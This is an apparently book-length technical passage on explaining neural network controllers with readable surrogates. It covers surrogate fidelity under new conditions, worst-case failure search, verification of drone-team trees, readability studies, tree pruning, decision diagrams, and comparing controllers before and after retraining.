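People often read a translation to predict what a network will do in a new situation. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions of a network allow such predictions. They trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The models had to predict the type of each closing bracket, which must match an opening bracket that may be far back in the string. The tests counted only pairs at least ten positions apart.

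The model's second layer finds the partner by comparing vectors of numbers. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors in ways that researchers commonly use to interpret networks. In one version, they kept only the few directions that best captured the vectors from 1,000 training strings. In another, they replaced each vector with the nearest of a limited set of typical ones. They then ran the simplified models on three kinds of new string:

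- strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, with different types of bracket
- strings with new patterns
- strings with deeper nesting

A simplified model, with its vectors reduced to four dimensions, made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original still answered almost perfectly, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. Someone who relied on the simplified model would have predicted failures that the original didn't have.

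Another simplification, which let each position take information only from the earlier position with the highest score, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original well except on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between the original and simplified versions of larger models that completed Java code when they tested them on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

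These simplified models kept most of the original network's weights. A tree fitted to recorded actions has none of them, so there is even less reason to expect it to match the network in new conditions.

The change can be much smaller than a new programming language. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, changed only how a simulator calculates movement. In one task, the controller must swing a pendulum up and balance it, using a motor too weak to lift it directly. At each step it loses points equal to the square of the pendulum's angle from upright, plus small amounts for speed and effort, so the best possible return is 0. In the other task, a cart must swing a pole up by moving back and forth.

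For each task, Cyranka and colleagues trained a large network and then fitted formulas of various lengths and a small network to its actions. They also tuned the numbers in the formulas and the small network to raise their return, because a pendulum formula had an average return of only −1,061 without tuning. For comparison, they included a pendulum formula that Landajuela and colleagues published in 2021.

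A simulator moves the pendulum forward in short time steps. One common method calculates the new angle from the old velocity, while another updates the velocity first and uses the new value. Both approximate the same physics, so a good controller should work with either. The table gives average returns over 100 runs:

| Pendulum controller | Simulator used in training | Other simulator |
|---|---|---|
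| Large network | −149 | −138 |
| Small network (10 units) | −157 | −304 |
| Formula by Landajuela and colleagues | −150 | −703 |
| Formula tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 |

Landajuela and colleagues' formula did as well as the large network in the training simulator, but its losses in the other simulator were about five times the network's. The changes on the cart-pole task were smaller but ranked in the same order. The large network's average return fell only from 383 to 381, while the small network's fell from 333 to 273 and the formula's from 334 to 220.

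### Searching for the worst case

An average over 100 random starts can also hide failures in the original conditions. Cyranka and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find starting states that lead to the greatest penalty over a long run. They looked for persistent solutions, which stay away from the target for a long time, and periodic orbits, which repeat the same unwanted motion forever. To rule out rounding errors, they checked each case with interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range certain to contain the true value.

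They list 119 proven periodic orbits for 11 pendulum formulas, and 142 persistent solutions for nine of these formulas. Five of the orbits occur in the training simulator, all with the gradient-tuned formula in the table. In these five orbits, the pendulum keeps spinning past the top. The search found no stable periodic orbit for the large network on the pendulum.

One failure is easy to follow by hand. The shortest gradient-tuned formula is:

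```
torque = -(1.074 * velocity * cos(angle) + 3.064 * sin(angle)) / 0.482
```

The angle is 0 when the pendulum is upright, and the motor limits the torque to between −2 and 2. In the simulator, the acceleration is 3 × torque + 15 × sin(angle). Suppose the pendulum is at rest at an angle of 2.73 radians, about 24° from hanging straight down, where the sine is 0.4. The formula gives a torque of −2.54, which the motor cuts to −2, so the acceleration is −6 + 6 = 0 and the pendulum stays where it is. The MountainCar policy has the same kind of fault, where the engine and gravity cancel out on the slope. From a start close to this position, the controller scored −7,483 in 1,000 steps and never balanced the pendulum. In the same simulator, the worst 1,000-step run that the search found for the large network scored −426.

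The number of proven failures is weak evidence that simpler controllers fail more often. Cyranka and colleagues list at most five examples for most combinations of controller and simulator, so the counts partly reflect how much searching and proving they did. The average returns and the worst runs are better evidence. In the training simulator, the worst 1,000-step run scored −426 for the large network, −927 for the small one and −874 for Landajuela and colleagues' formula. In the other simulator, the corresponding scores were −401, −747 and −5,391.

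The cart-pole results are less consistent. With half the usual time step and the method that updates velocity first, the large network's worst run scored about −396,000, compared with −11,200 for the formula. Cyranka and colleagues also proved that this network has four periodic orbits, though in these the pole only wobbles within about 3.5° of upright. So a large network can also fail seriously, and a reader can't infer a teacher network's failures from those of its formula.

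To explain a network, an engineer can adapt this search to run both controllers from each start. The search then looks for starts with the largest difference in return, or the earliest disagreement, rather than starts with a low return.

### What a proof about a surrogate covers

Unlike a search, which can miss a failure, a proof covers every case within its assumptions. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to obtain such proofs for a team of drones. In the main experiment, five simulated drones search a 20 × 20 grid for three targets. At each step, each drone moves in one of four directions or stays put, and sends its neighbours one of 128 messages.

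Farooq and Iqbal thought a direct proof about the networks was infeasible, so they fitted a tree to each drone's decisions. A tree with 15 levels has about 1,800 internal nodes, and one with 20 levels has about 4,200. The 15-level trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of 20,000 held-out states. Agreement was 78.2% when the only features were the drones' raw observations.

They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program known as a probabilistic model checker. PRISM works through every state that the model can reach and calculates the probability of an event such as a collision. Farooq and Iqbal checked 18 properties, of which five concerned safety, six progress and seven cooperation. The model met 16 of them, including all five for safety. To see whether the results carried over, they also ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes. The table shows five of the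 properties:

| Property | Requirement | Tree model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones capture all targets within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

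The proof doesn't establish that the networks collide in at most 1% of runs. The trees and the networks steer the same course until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree during a run is at most the number of steps times the disagreement rate, so the networks' collision probability can exceed the trees' by at most that product. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the product is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge.

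The bound guarantees at most 1% for the networks only if the disagreement rate for the whole team is no more than (0.01 − 0.003) / 200, or 0.0035%. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 86,000 independent states with no mismatches.

The evidence about the networks therefore comes from the simulations, and it is fairly good for the conditions they covered. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred close to another drone, while 68% occurred where a drone had at least three neighbours within message range. This may explain why the collision rates match better than the capture rates. But an engineer could run the same simulations without any trees and get the same collision rate of 0.2%.

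The calculation doesn't describe the trees exactly either. In PRISM's model, a drone sometimes takes a random action instead of the one its tree prescribes, more often at leaves where the tree matched the network less closely. To keep the calculation manageable, the model follows two drones at a time, and the others move according to statistics from 1,000 recorded runs. Farooq and Iqbal describe the result as verification of an approximation and don't claim that its errors are always on the safe side.

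Some of their numbers are also hard to reconcile. There are only three targets, so capturing at least three is the same as capturing all of them. Yet the model passes a 70% requirement for the first and reaches only 43.8% for the second, over the same 200 steps. For seven drones, they put the worst-case error from the recorded statistics at 1.68 percentage points and conclude that the collision rate would still be well below 1%. That can't be right, because an error that large could put the rate above 1%.

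A proof about a tree covers the system in operation if engineers deploy the tree itself. It covers the network only if the tree and the network are equivalent throughout the domain of the proof. An exact translation guarantees this equivalence, and in a task with few enough states, a computer can check it by comparing the two in every state. Farooq and Iqbal also mention tools that query the network itself while building the model, so they need no surrogate, but these tools work only for single controllers.

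Unless the tree and the network are equivalent, a proof about the tree may not hold for the network. Bastani and colleagues' 31-node Pong tree had a fault that its network lacked, and a proof attempt exposed it. A fault that only the network has is more dangerous, because a proof that the tree is safe will not reveal it.

### Agreement of the internal computation

Two controllers can take the same action in every state and still calculate it differently. Liu and colleagues point out that full equivalence would require the same process as well as the same results, and that methods like theirs have to assume the process matches because the results do. The difference matters to anyone who wants to predict how changing the weights would affect the network.

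Researchers test claims about a network's internal computation with interchange interventions, which copy values from one run of the network into another. According to the explanation of the Breakout network, four units calculate the column where the ball will land. To test this, an engineer could run the network on two boards, one where the ball will land on the left and one where it will land on the right. The engineer would then rerun the network on the first board with the four units set to their values from the second. If the explanation is correct, the paddle should now move right.

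In trained networks, a quantity is often spread over many units, so researchers may first have to search for the combination to copy. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that this search can produce an "interpretability illusion", in which the copied values change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to Makelov and colleagues' training and evaluation methods. Given this dispute, an intervention is better evidence when it also works on inputs that weren't used to find the combination.

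This test doesn't work on most surrogates, because a fitted tree has no intermediate values that correspond to anything in the network. An engineer can still compare which inputs the surrogate and the network depend on, as Dmitruka and Freivalds did for the power grid.

### What to report

The statement that a tree has 98% fidelity leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. Here is an invented report on a tree that imitates a MountainCar network:

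| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Teacher | a network that always takes its first choice |
| Surrogate | a tree with 31 nodes, fitted to 400 other runs |
| Test states | about 60,000, from 500 new runs by the teacher |
| Agreement on the teacher's states | 98% of states; no disagreement in 22% of runs |
| Commonest action | push right, in 55% of states |
| Agreement on the surrogate's states | 96.5%, from 500 runs by the tree |
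| Where they disagree | mostly when the car is almost still |
| Average return from the same starts | teacher −119, tree −123 |
| Worst return from the same starts | teacher −140, tree −200 |
| Changed conditions | 91% agreement with gravity 10% stronger |
| Worst-case search | 10,000 starts; the tree fails from positions between −0.41 and −0.40, the teacher from none |
| Proofs | none |
| Internal computation | not compared |

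If the actions are continuous, exact matches are rare, so the engineer should report the typical and largest differences between the two controllers' actions. Each percentage also needs a margin of error, which the engineer should calculate from whole runs because states within a run resemble one another. One way is to draw 500 runs at random from the 500 test runs, allowing repeats, recalculate the agreement, and do this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate margin.

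## Checking that people can read the result

Agreement with the network is useful only if someone can follow the readable form, and trees and programs aren't always easy to follow. An engineer could print Craven's elevator network as a Python program of sums and comparisons, but it would still contain 1,002 weights and biases. VIPER's tree for half-cheetah has 9,757 nodes. Researchers often claim that such forms are readable without testing the claim. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that presented temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen when, as something people can interpret. None of the papers had tested this on anyone except their own authors.

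### One action or the whole policy

Lipton's two senses of simulatability are working out one action and reading the whole policy. As a decision tree grows, the second becomes harder much faster than the first. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, each test halves the number of leaves still possible, so a person reaches an action after 10 tests, but the whole tree has 1,023. Doubling the number of leaves adds one test to each decision and 1,024 tests to the whole tree.

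In a neural network, every weight can affect every decision. Compare the tree with a small network that has 8 inputs, two layers of 16 units and 4 outputs:

| | Tree with 1,024 leaves | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Work for one action | 10 comparisons | 448 multiplications, plus additions |
| Numbers in the whole policy | 1,023 thresholds | 484 weights and biases |

The tree is far easier to use for a single decision, but the network contains fewer than half as many numbers.

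Few real trees are balanced, so the work per decision also depends on how often each state occurs. Suppose one leaf covers 90% of states and takes three tests to reach, while the other states need 12 tests on average. A decision then takes an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.9 tests. Someone who tries the tree on a few typical states will find it easy to follow, even if it has hundreds of other branches. The 15-level trees that Farooq and Iqbal fitted to their drones need at most 15 tests per decision but contain about 1,800 tests in total.

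An operator who wants to know why a controller took one action needs to understand only one branch of the tree, but an engineer who has to approve the controller needs to understand the whole tree, because a fault could be in any branch.

### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used measurements a computer can make. They use the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

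Both measurements depend on how the programmer wrote the policy. A typical program calls a library with a line such as `policy.predict(state)`, which hides the arithmetic. The library may also run one kind of policy with faster operations than another. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python that performs one operation at a time, like the MountainCar policy with three formulas, and run all the policies on the same type of processor. Without unfolding, policies of the same class scored almost the same even when one had many more parameters than another. That contradicts earlier studies in which people found trees of some sizes easier to understand than others.

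The readability ranking of policy classes depended on the measure. Trees were more readable than small neural networks when measured by running time, but when measured by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No class gave the best compromise between readability and return on every task. By both measures, a small network did best on LunarLander, where the controller must land a spacecraft gently, and a tree did best on Pong. The number of quantities in the state was the best predictor of both running time and size, so a task with many inputs will probably need a less readable policy.

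These proxies miss some of what makes code easy or hard for a person to read. Multiplying two decimals takes a processor about as little effort as comparing them but is harder for a person, so running time probably understates how hard a formula is to read. Wang and colleagues consider formulas easier to read than trees, but the user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite found the opposite. Helpful names increase the size in bytes, since `ball_height > paddle_height` is longer than `s[3] > s[7]`. Unfolding turns a loop that repeats three lines 100 times into 300 lines, though a person would need to read only three. The measurements are therefore most useful for comparing policies of the same kind, written in the same style.

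### Asking people to predict an action

The most direct test of the first sense is to give people a state and the readable form and ask which action follows. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* describes such a study with 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning. In four trials, they used a decision tree to work out which action it would choose in situations from Ms. Pac-Man. Accuracy was the share of their answers that matched the tree. As a separate measure of trust, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they would rely on the tree's decisions. *ReShap* describes almost the same study with 50 participants.

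Accuracy in this task is weak evidence of understanding. The tree tests 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. One branch prescribes action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. Anyone who can compare numbers can predict the action correctly without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man is heading for a pellet or running from a ghost. The SILVER paper lists the unnamed features among its limitations. It also concludes that the method substantially improves human understanding, but participants predicted actions from only one tree. To show an improvement, the study would have needed a second group that worked from another readable form or from recordings of the game.

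Trust ratings are an even worse measure of understanding. A clear explanation of a dangerous controller should lower people's trust in it, so high ratings suggest understanding only if the same people give low ratings to bad controllers.

### Asking people to judge a whole set of rules

Siu and colleagues tested something closer to the second sense. They recruited 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with proving things about systems. Each participant judged 30 sets of rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to avoid stationary red opponents, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants had to decide whether every plan that follows the rules would win, some plan that follows them would lose, or no plan could follow them.

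Here is an invented set of rules in plain English:

```
always, from step 0 to step 30:    stay 2 squares away from red
at some point, from step 0 to 30:  stand on the flag
```

The right answer is that a plan can follow both rules and still lose. For example, a blue robot that stays on the flag until the end follows both rules but never brings the flag home. People may miss this because they can easily picture a robot that avoids red, fetches the flag and goes home.

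On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%. Always answering "valid" would score about 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid, meaning that every plan that followed them won. Participants were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. This matters for safety because a reader with the same habit will tend to overlook the failures that a translation should reveal.

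Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Their scores did not differ significantly between the formats, although they tended to prefer the English. An engineer who asks colleagues which version they like best may therefore learn little about which one they understand. Rule complexity had no significant effect on scores either, but all the rules were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

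People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident in both their right and wrong answers. Among all participants, confidence was only slightly higher for correct answers. A reader's confidence that a controller is safe is therefore poor evidence of its safety.

Rules allow many plans, while most controllers pick one action in each state. This makes rules harder to judge in one respect, so the 45% figure doesn't predict how well people would read a small tree. But someone who has to decide whether a controller always succeeds must also think about many possible runs. With the three-formula MountainCar policy, a reader can calculate any single action with a few multiplications, but it takes more work to discover that the car gets stuck when it starts at −0.4. Siu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students on a verification course also did worse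 on harder questions, interpreting symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%.

### Testing a translation on its readers

An engineer can combine these tasks into a test for the people who will use the translation:

1. Show a state and ask for the action.
2. Show a starting state and ask how the run will end.
3. Show two versions of the controller, one with a deliberate fault, and ask which one is faulty.

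Siu and colleagues recommend something like the third task. They suggest showing several sets of rules and asking which is valid, so that a reader who tends to approve whatever they see gains no advantage. With two versions, a reader who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average. Another group should answer the second and third questions after watching recordings of the controllers, without seeing the code. If both groups do equally well, the code isn't helping. The faults should include some that affect only rare states, because a reader could find a common fault by watching a few runs.

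### Pruning a tree

If readers fail because the tree is too big, the engineer can prune it, which means replacing some branches with single leaves. Ringer and Tokic started from trees with up to 1,024 leaves and tried three ways of choosing the branches. Two of them look only at the tree and its training data. They cut everything below a certain depth, or replace branches where nearly all the training states have the same action. The third method runs the controller and did best on most tasks:

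1. Count how often each node of the tree comes into use during runs.
2. Remove a batch of the least-used nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. Accept the change if the return is above a limit. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which changes no decisions.
6. Repeat until no more nodes can go.

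The limit for each change is

```
limit = min( max(previous return - d, floor), original return - d )
```

Here d is the largest loss allowed in one change, and the floor is the lowest return the engineer will accept. Suppose the original return is 236, d is 12 and the floor is 190. If the previous tree scored 226, the next one must score at least 214. If the previous tree scored 250 by luck, the limit is 224 (236 − 12) instead of 238 (250 − 12), so one lucky measurement doesn't block further pruning. Because each limit depends on the previous tree, small losses can add up until the return reaches the floor.

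For a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, where the neural teacher's return was 262, the results included these trees:

| Leaves | Average return | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ±95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | ±125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | ±149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | ±164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | ±119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | ±91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | ±157.2 |

The return doesn't fall steadily as the tree shrinks. The tree with 32 leaves did much better than the one with 126, and it kept 87% of the largest tree's return with 31 tests instead of 1,023. Pruning helps mainly with reading the whole policy, because the number of tests for one decision would only halve, from 10 to 5, if both trees were balanced.

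Some of the 32-leaf tree's advantage may be luck, since the trees with 31 and 33 leaves scored lower. If each average came from 100 runs, its margin of error would be about 18 points. An engineer who picks the best of many pruned trees should test it again on new runs. Fitting a tree with a limit of 32 leaves from the start is also worth trying, because it takes much less computation and may work as well.

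Pruning by use and return can also remove branches that matter. Suppose a branch is used in one run out of 1,000 and prevents a crash that would lower the return by 300 points. Removing it lowers the average return by 0.3, far too little to notice. The method checks only the return, so an engineer who wants to explain the network has to repeat the agreement tests after pruning.

Ringer and Tokic accept that the number of leaves may be a poor measure of readability, because a larger tree with clear features can be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure features.

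### Merging repeated branches

A tree often contains the same group of tests in several places. In this invented tree for a car, the speed test appears twice:

```
road wet?
    yes: speed > 50?
             yes: brake
             no:  coast
    no:  bend ahead?
             yes: speed > 50?
                      yes: brake
                      no:  coast
             no:  accelerate
```

A decision diagram includes the repeated part once and lets several branches lead to it:

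```
start: road wet?     yes: go to S    no: go to B
B:     bend ahead?   yes: go to S    no: accelerate
S:     speed > 50?   yes: brake      no: coast
```

The diagram has three tests instead of four, and a reader can see that the same rule applies on wet roads and bends. The number of tests for any one decision is unchanged.

An older type, the binary decision diagram, merges branches in this way but converts every number into binary digits, so a simple test such as "temperature ≤ 19" takes at least five yes-or-no questions. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, keep the test as a single question. They start with a decision tree, arrange its tests in the same order along every path and merge identical parts. They then look for a better order and remove impossible branches. For example, a path on which x is greater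 than 2 doesn't need a test for whether x is greater than 0.

On standard benchmarks, the new diagrams were on average 77% smaller than binary diagrams, while decision trees were 73% smaller. Going by these averages, the new diagrams were about 15% smaller than the trees, but they were at least as small as the trees in only half of the cases. A diagram can be larger because it must keep its tests in the same order along every path, while a tree can put the most useful test first in each branch. An engineer can build both and keep the one that is easier to read.

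The final step of the method shrinks the diagram by changing the actions for states that aren't in the original data. Chakraborty and colleagues worked with controllers that software tools had computed as tables, where the missing states may never occur. But a surrogate's training data contain only a sample of the states that the network can receive as input, so this step can change the surrogate's action in a state that the sample missed. An engineer should skip the step or test agreement again afterwards.

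Chakraborty and colleagues argue that smaller diagrams are easier to understand because the simplest explanation is the best, and they compare merging to avoiding duplicate code. This argument doesn't show that people find the smaller diagrams easier to read. Jumping to a shared part may be harder to follow on paper than reading the same two lines twice.

### Language models as stand-in readers

A language model can answer questions about far more policies than a group of volunteers can. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, by Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, proposes measuring the readability of programs using a language model that explains them. Kohler and colleagues mention this proposal but object that querying large models is inefficient in experiments as large as theirs.

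A more serious problem is that language models can read things that people can't. If a language model's success were the standard, the 20,486 weights of the Breakout network that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 decompiled would count as readable. A model's failure may be more informative than its success, because code that confuses a capable model will probably confuse a busy engineer too.

A model may also rely on what it already knows about a task, as Astra seems to have done when it called the asteroid game Frogger. A model that has read about MountainCar could correctly say that a controller pushes in the direction of travel without following the code. To check for this, an engineer can swap two actions or move a threshold in the code and ask again. If the behaviour has changed but the answer hasn't, the model wasn't reading the policy.

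Fluent explanations can hide the same weakness. *ReShap* uses a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe its trees in plain language. But its trees for the Atari games test unnamed features, and readers can't learn what feature 13 means in the game from a well-written description unless someone has worked that out.

Before using a language model in place of human readers, an engineer could ask the model and a group of people the same questions about 20 policies. If the model makes mistakes on the same policies that people find hard, it can help to choose between further versions. If the model answers everything correctly, its score can't distinguish the policies that people can read from those they can't.

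## Comparing a controller before and after training

Engineers often train a controller more than once, for example to adapt it to a changed task, to correct a fault, or to let it keep learning while in use. Afterwards, someone has to find out which decisions changed and whether those changes were intended. The obvious approach is to translate both versions into readable rules or code and compare them. This works best when the first version was already rules or code.

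### Writing rules into a network and reading them back

KBANN, a method for building neural networks from written rules, makes it possible to compare a network's rules before and after training. Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes three steps: write the rules into a network, train it on examples, and extract the revised rules. The network is a classifier rather than a controller, but the comparison would work the same way for a controller.

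One task is to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a protein attaches so that a cell can start reading a gene. DNA is written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. According to rules from the biological literature, a promoter needs two binding sites, about 35 and 10 letters before the start of the gene, and a suitable twist in the molecule (labelled "conformation" in the rules).

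KBANN creates a unit for each rule, gives large weights to the rule's conditions, and sets the threshold so that the unit switches on only when the rule holds. It also adds connections with small weights so that the network can learn to use inputs that the rules ignore. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

The method extracts rules from the network's weights. In one example, a unit has seven inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. Three weights are about 6.1, four are about 1.1, and the unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 10.9. Two large weights add up to 12.2, which exceeds the threshold, but one large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5. The small weights therefore never matter, and the unit switches on when at least two of the three inputs with large weights are 1. The method finds such rules by grouping similar weights, replacing each weight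 with its group's average, and deleting groups that have no effect. It then adjusts the thresholds and writes out a rule for each unit.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, print the promoter rules before and after training. One rule for the first binding site covers the letters 37 to 32 places before the start of the gene:

```
before: C T T G A C    all six letters must match
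after:  C - T G A C    any three of these five letters must match
```

The string CATGTT fails the old rule but satisfies the new one, because its C, first T and G match. If all four letters were equally likely, about one random string in 4,096 would satisfy the old rule and about one in ten the new one. The top rule had required the binding sites and the right conformation, but after training it required only the binding sites. A program that revises rules without a neural network also dropped the conformation rules, so they probably disappeared because of the data, not the extraction method.

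The original rules were too strict to be useful. They rejected all 106 examples, and because half of those were promoters, they were right 50% of the time. The extracted rules were more accurate on new examples, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly from the trained network's. On a second task, finding the points where cells cut superfluous pieces out of a DNA sequence, the original rules were right 61% of the time. The extracted rules again did better than the originals and about as well as the network.

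The extracted rules show most of what the network learned in training, but few of its remaining errors. On the training examples, they agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for the second task. Where the network was wrong, agreement fell to 10% and 31%.

### Why the weights can't be compared line by line

The rules before and after training are easy to match up because every unit in a KBANN network starts with a name. The method assumes that a unit still represents the same thing after training. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually quite stable, but they cite earlier work suggesting that this may not be true in general. Training can also create features that no original rule mentions. Towell, Craven and Shavlik extract separate rules for these in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1991).

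Most networks start from random weights, so their units have no names, and the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Here is the two-unit steering network from earlier, written in two ways:

```
version 1:  h1 = max(0, p + v)      h2 = max(0, v - 0.5)
            score = h1 - 2*h2 - 0.2

version 2:  h1 = max(0, v - 0.5)    h2 = max(0, p + v)
            score = -2*h1 + h2 - 0.2
```

Six of the nine weights and constants differ, but the two versions steer identically. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function a network computes, and a layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. The function also stays the same if every weight and constant feeding into a ReLU is doubled and the weights on its output are halved. Two networks trained from different random starting points may therefore behave alike and have no weights in common.

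If training continues from the old weights, the units usually keep their places, so subtracting one set of weights from the other makes more sense. But the size of a weight change is still a poor predictor of its effect. In version 1, changing the −2 to −200 has no effect on the car's actions as long as v stays below 0.5. Changing the −0.2 to −0.3 makes the car steer right instead of left wherever p + v is between 0.2 and 0.3.

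### A network that changes in flight

The problem is more urgent when a network keeps learning after deployment, because the version that engineers tested is no longer the one in use. In 2004, Darrah, Taylor and Skias studied such a network in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*. It was part of an experimental flight control system for an F-15 and learned during flight so the system could adapt to problems such as a failed actuator (the device that moves a control surface).

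The network stores a set of reference points and assigns each input to the nearest one. It can add points as it learns. To extract rules, Darrah and colleagues collect all the inputs that belong to one point and record the lowest and highest value of each variable. One rule, with rounded numbers and only the first of its four outputs, is:

```
if   mach      is between 0.739 and 0.774
and  altitude  is between 20,271 and 21,234
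and  alpha     is between 2.15 and 2.46
and  beta      is between -0.079 and 0.004
then cma       is between 0.346 and 0.409
```

Alpha and beta are angles between the aircraft and the airflow, and cma describes how the aircraft's nose tends to pitch. An engineer can compare the ranges in the rules with the system's written requirements. For example, if the network's reference points start at zero, some rules may cover altitudes or speeds at which the aircraft never flies. The engineer could see this in the rules without a test flight.

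Darrah and colleagues suggest extracting rules repeatedly to follow the network as it adapts. However, their experiments don't compare rules from different moments of a flight, and the rules may not be accurate enough for such a comparison. On a standard set of 150 flowers from three species, the rules and the network agreed in 82% of cases. They had not yet settled on a way to measure accuracy on flight data. Some of the error arises because the rules describe boxes, while the network's regions can have slanted borders. The boxes can leave gaps. For example, an altitude of 20,268 falls outside all three rules they print. The rules could describe the borders more exactly, but Darrah and colleagues warn that the result might be no easier to understand than the network's weights.

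### Different texts for almost the same network

Fitted trees can also differ for reasons unrelated to the network. CART picks the test that lowers the impurity most, and two tests are often almost equally good. If testing the velocity lowers the impurity by 0.200 and testing the position lowers it by 0.199, a few different states in the sample can reverse the order. The tree then starts with a different test, which divides the states into different groups, so all the later tests may change.

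Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, measured how much this matters. They ran an experiment 100 times with fresh data, each time training a model on 1,000 points and fitting trees to its predictions. These trees have a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed answer. The table shows the results for SLIM, one of their four fitting methods, which tries every possible split and makes one only if it reduces the error by a minimum share. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the tree reproduces on new data.

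| Model | Minimum improvement per split | Fewest leaves | Most leaves | Mean fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 10% | 5 | 16 | 99.6% |
| Linear model | 5% | 14 | 16 | 99.9% |
| XGBoost | 10% | 2 | 14 | 98.1% |
| XGBoost | 5% | 8 | 17 | 99.1% |

XGBoost combines many small trees, so the model may have changed somewhat between repetitions. The linear model is a cleaner test because its accuracy hardly varied. Yet with the 10% setting, one tree fitted to it had 5 leaves and another had 16. Someone comparing these two trees could easily conclude that the model had become much more complicated. Tree sizes varied less with the 5% setting and with two other fitting methods, which use a statistical test to choose the variable to split on.

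The number of leaves is only a rough measure, so Herbinger and colleagues also use the Rand index. This is the share of all pairs of data points that the two trees group the same way, meaning that both trees put the pair in the same leaf or both put it in different leaves. Two trees that divide the data identically score 1, even if their splits are in a different order.

An engineer can measure this noise by fitting two trees to the old controller, in separate runs, before comparing it with the new one. If those two trees differ from each other as much as the old controller's tree differs from the new controller's, the difference between the old and new trees is not evidence that training changed anything.

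### How far two surrogates can misjudge a change

Fidelity puts a limit on what a comparison of surrogates can show. Let the change between two controllers be the share of states in which they choose different actions. If the old and new networks differ in some state, then at least one of three things must be true there: the old tree differs from the old network, the two trees differ from each other, or the new tree differs from the new network. If none of them were true, all four would choose the same action. Adding up the shares gives

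```
change between networks <= error of old tree
                         + change between trees
                         + error of new tree
```

The true change between the networks differs from the change between their trees by at most the sum of the two trees' errors. This follows from applying the triangle inequality twice, the second time with the trees and networks swapped. The bound holds only if the changes and errors are all measured as shares of states under the same distribution.

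Suppose each tree has a fidelity of 97% and the trees differ in 5% of states. The trees' error rates add up to 6%, so the networks could differ in anywhere from 0 to 11% of states. In 1,000 states, each tree is wrong in about 30, and the trees differ in 50. If the networks are identical, the trees could make the same mistake in 5 states and each make 25 mistakes that the other doesn't, which produces the 50 differences. At the other extreme, all 50 differences are real, and the networks also differ in 60 other states where one tree's mistake makes the trees agree.

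An engineer comparing only the two trees can be sure the controller changed only if the trees differ by more than their combined errors. With 97% fidelity, they must differ on more than 6% of inputs, which is more than many rounds of training would change. With the 82% agreement that Darrah and colleagues measured on flowers, they would have to differ on more than 36%.

### Comparing the actions directly

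If both networks are still available, an engineer can compare them directly by giving them the same states and counting how often their actions differ. The count has sampling error, but it avoids the error that comes from approximating each network with a readable form. A readable form is then needed only to describe where the actions differ.

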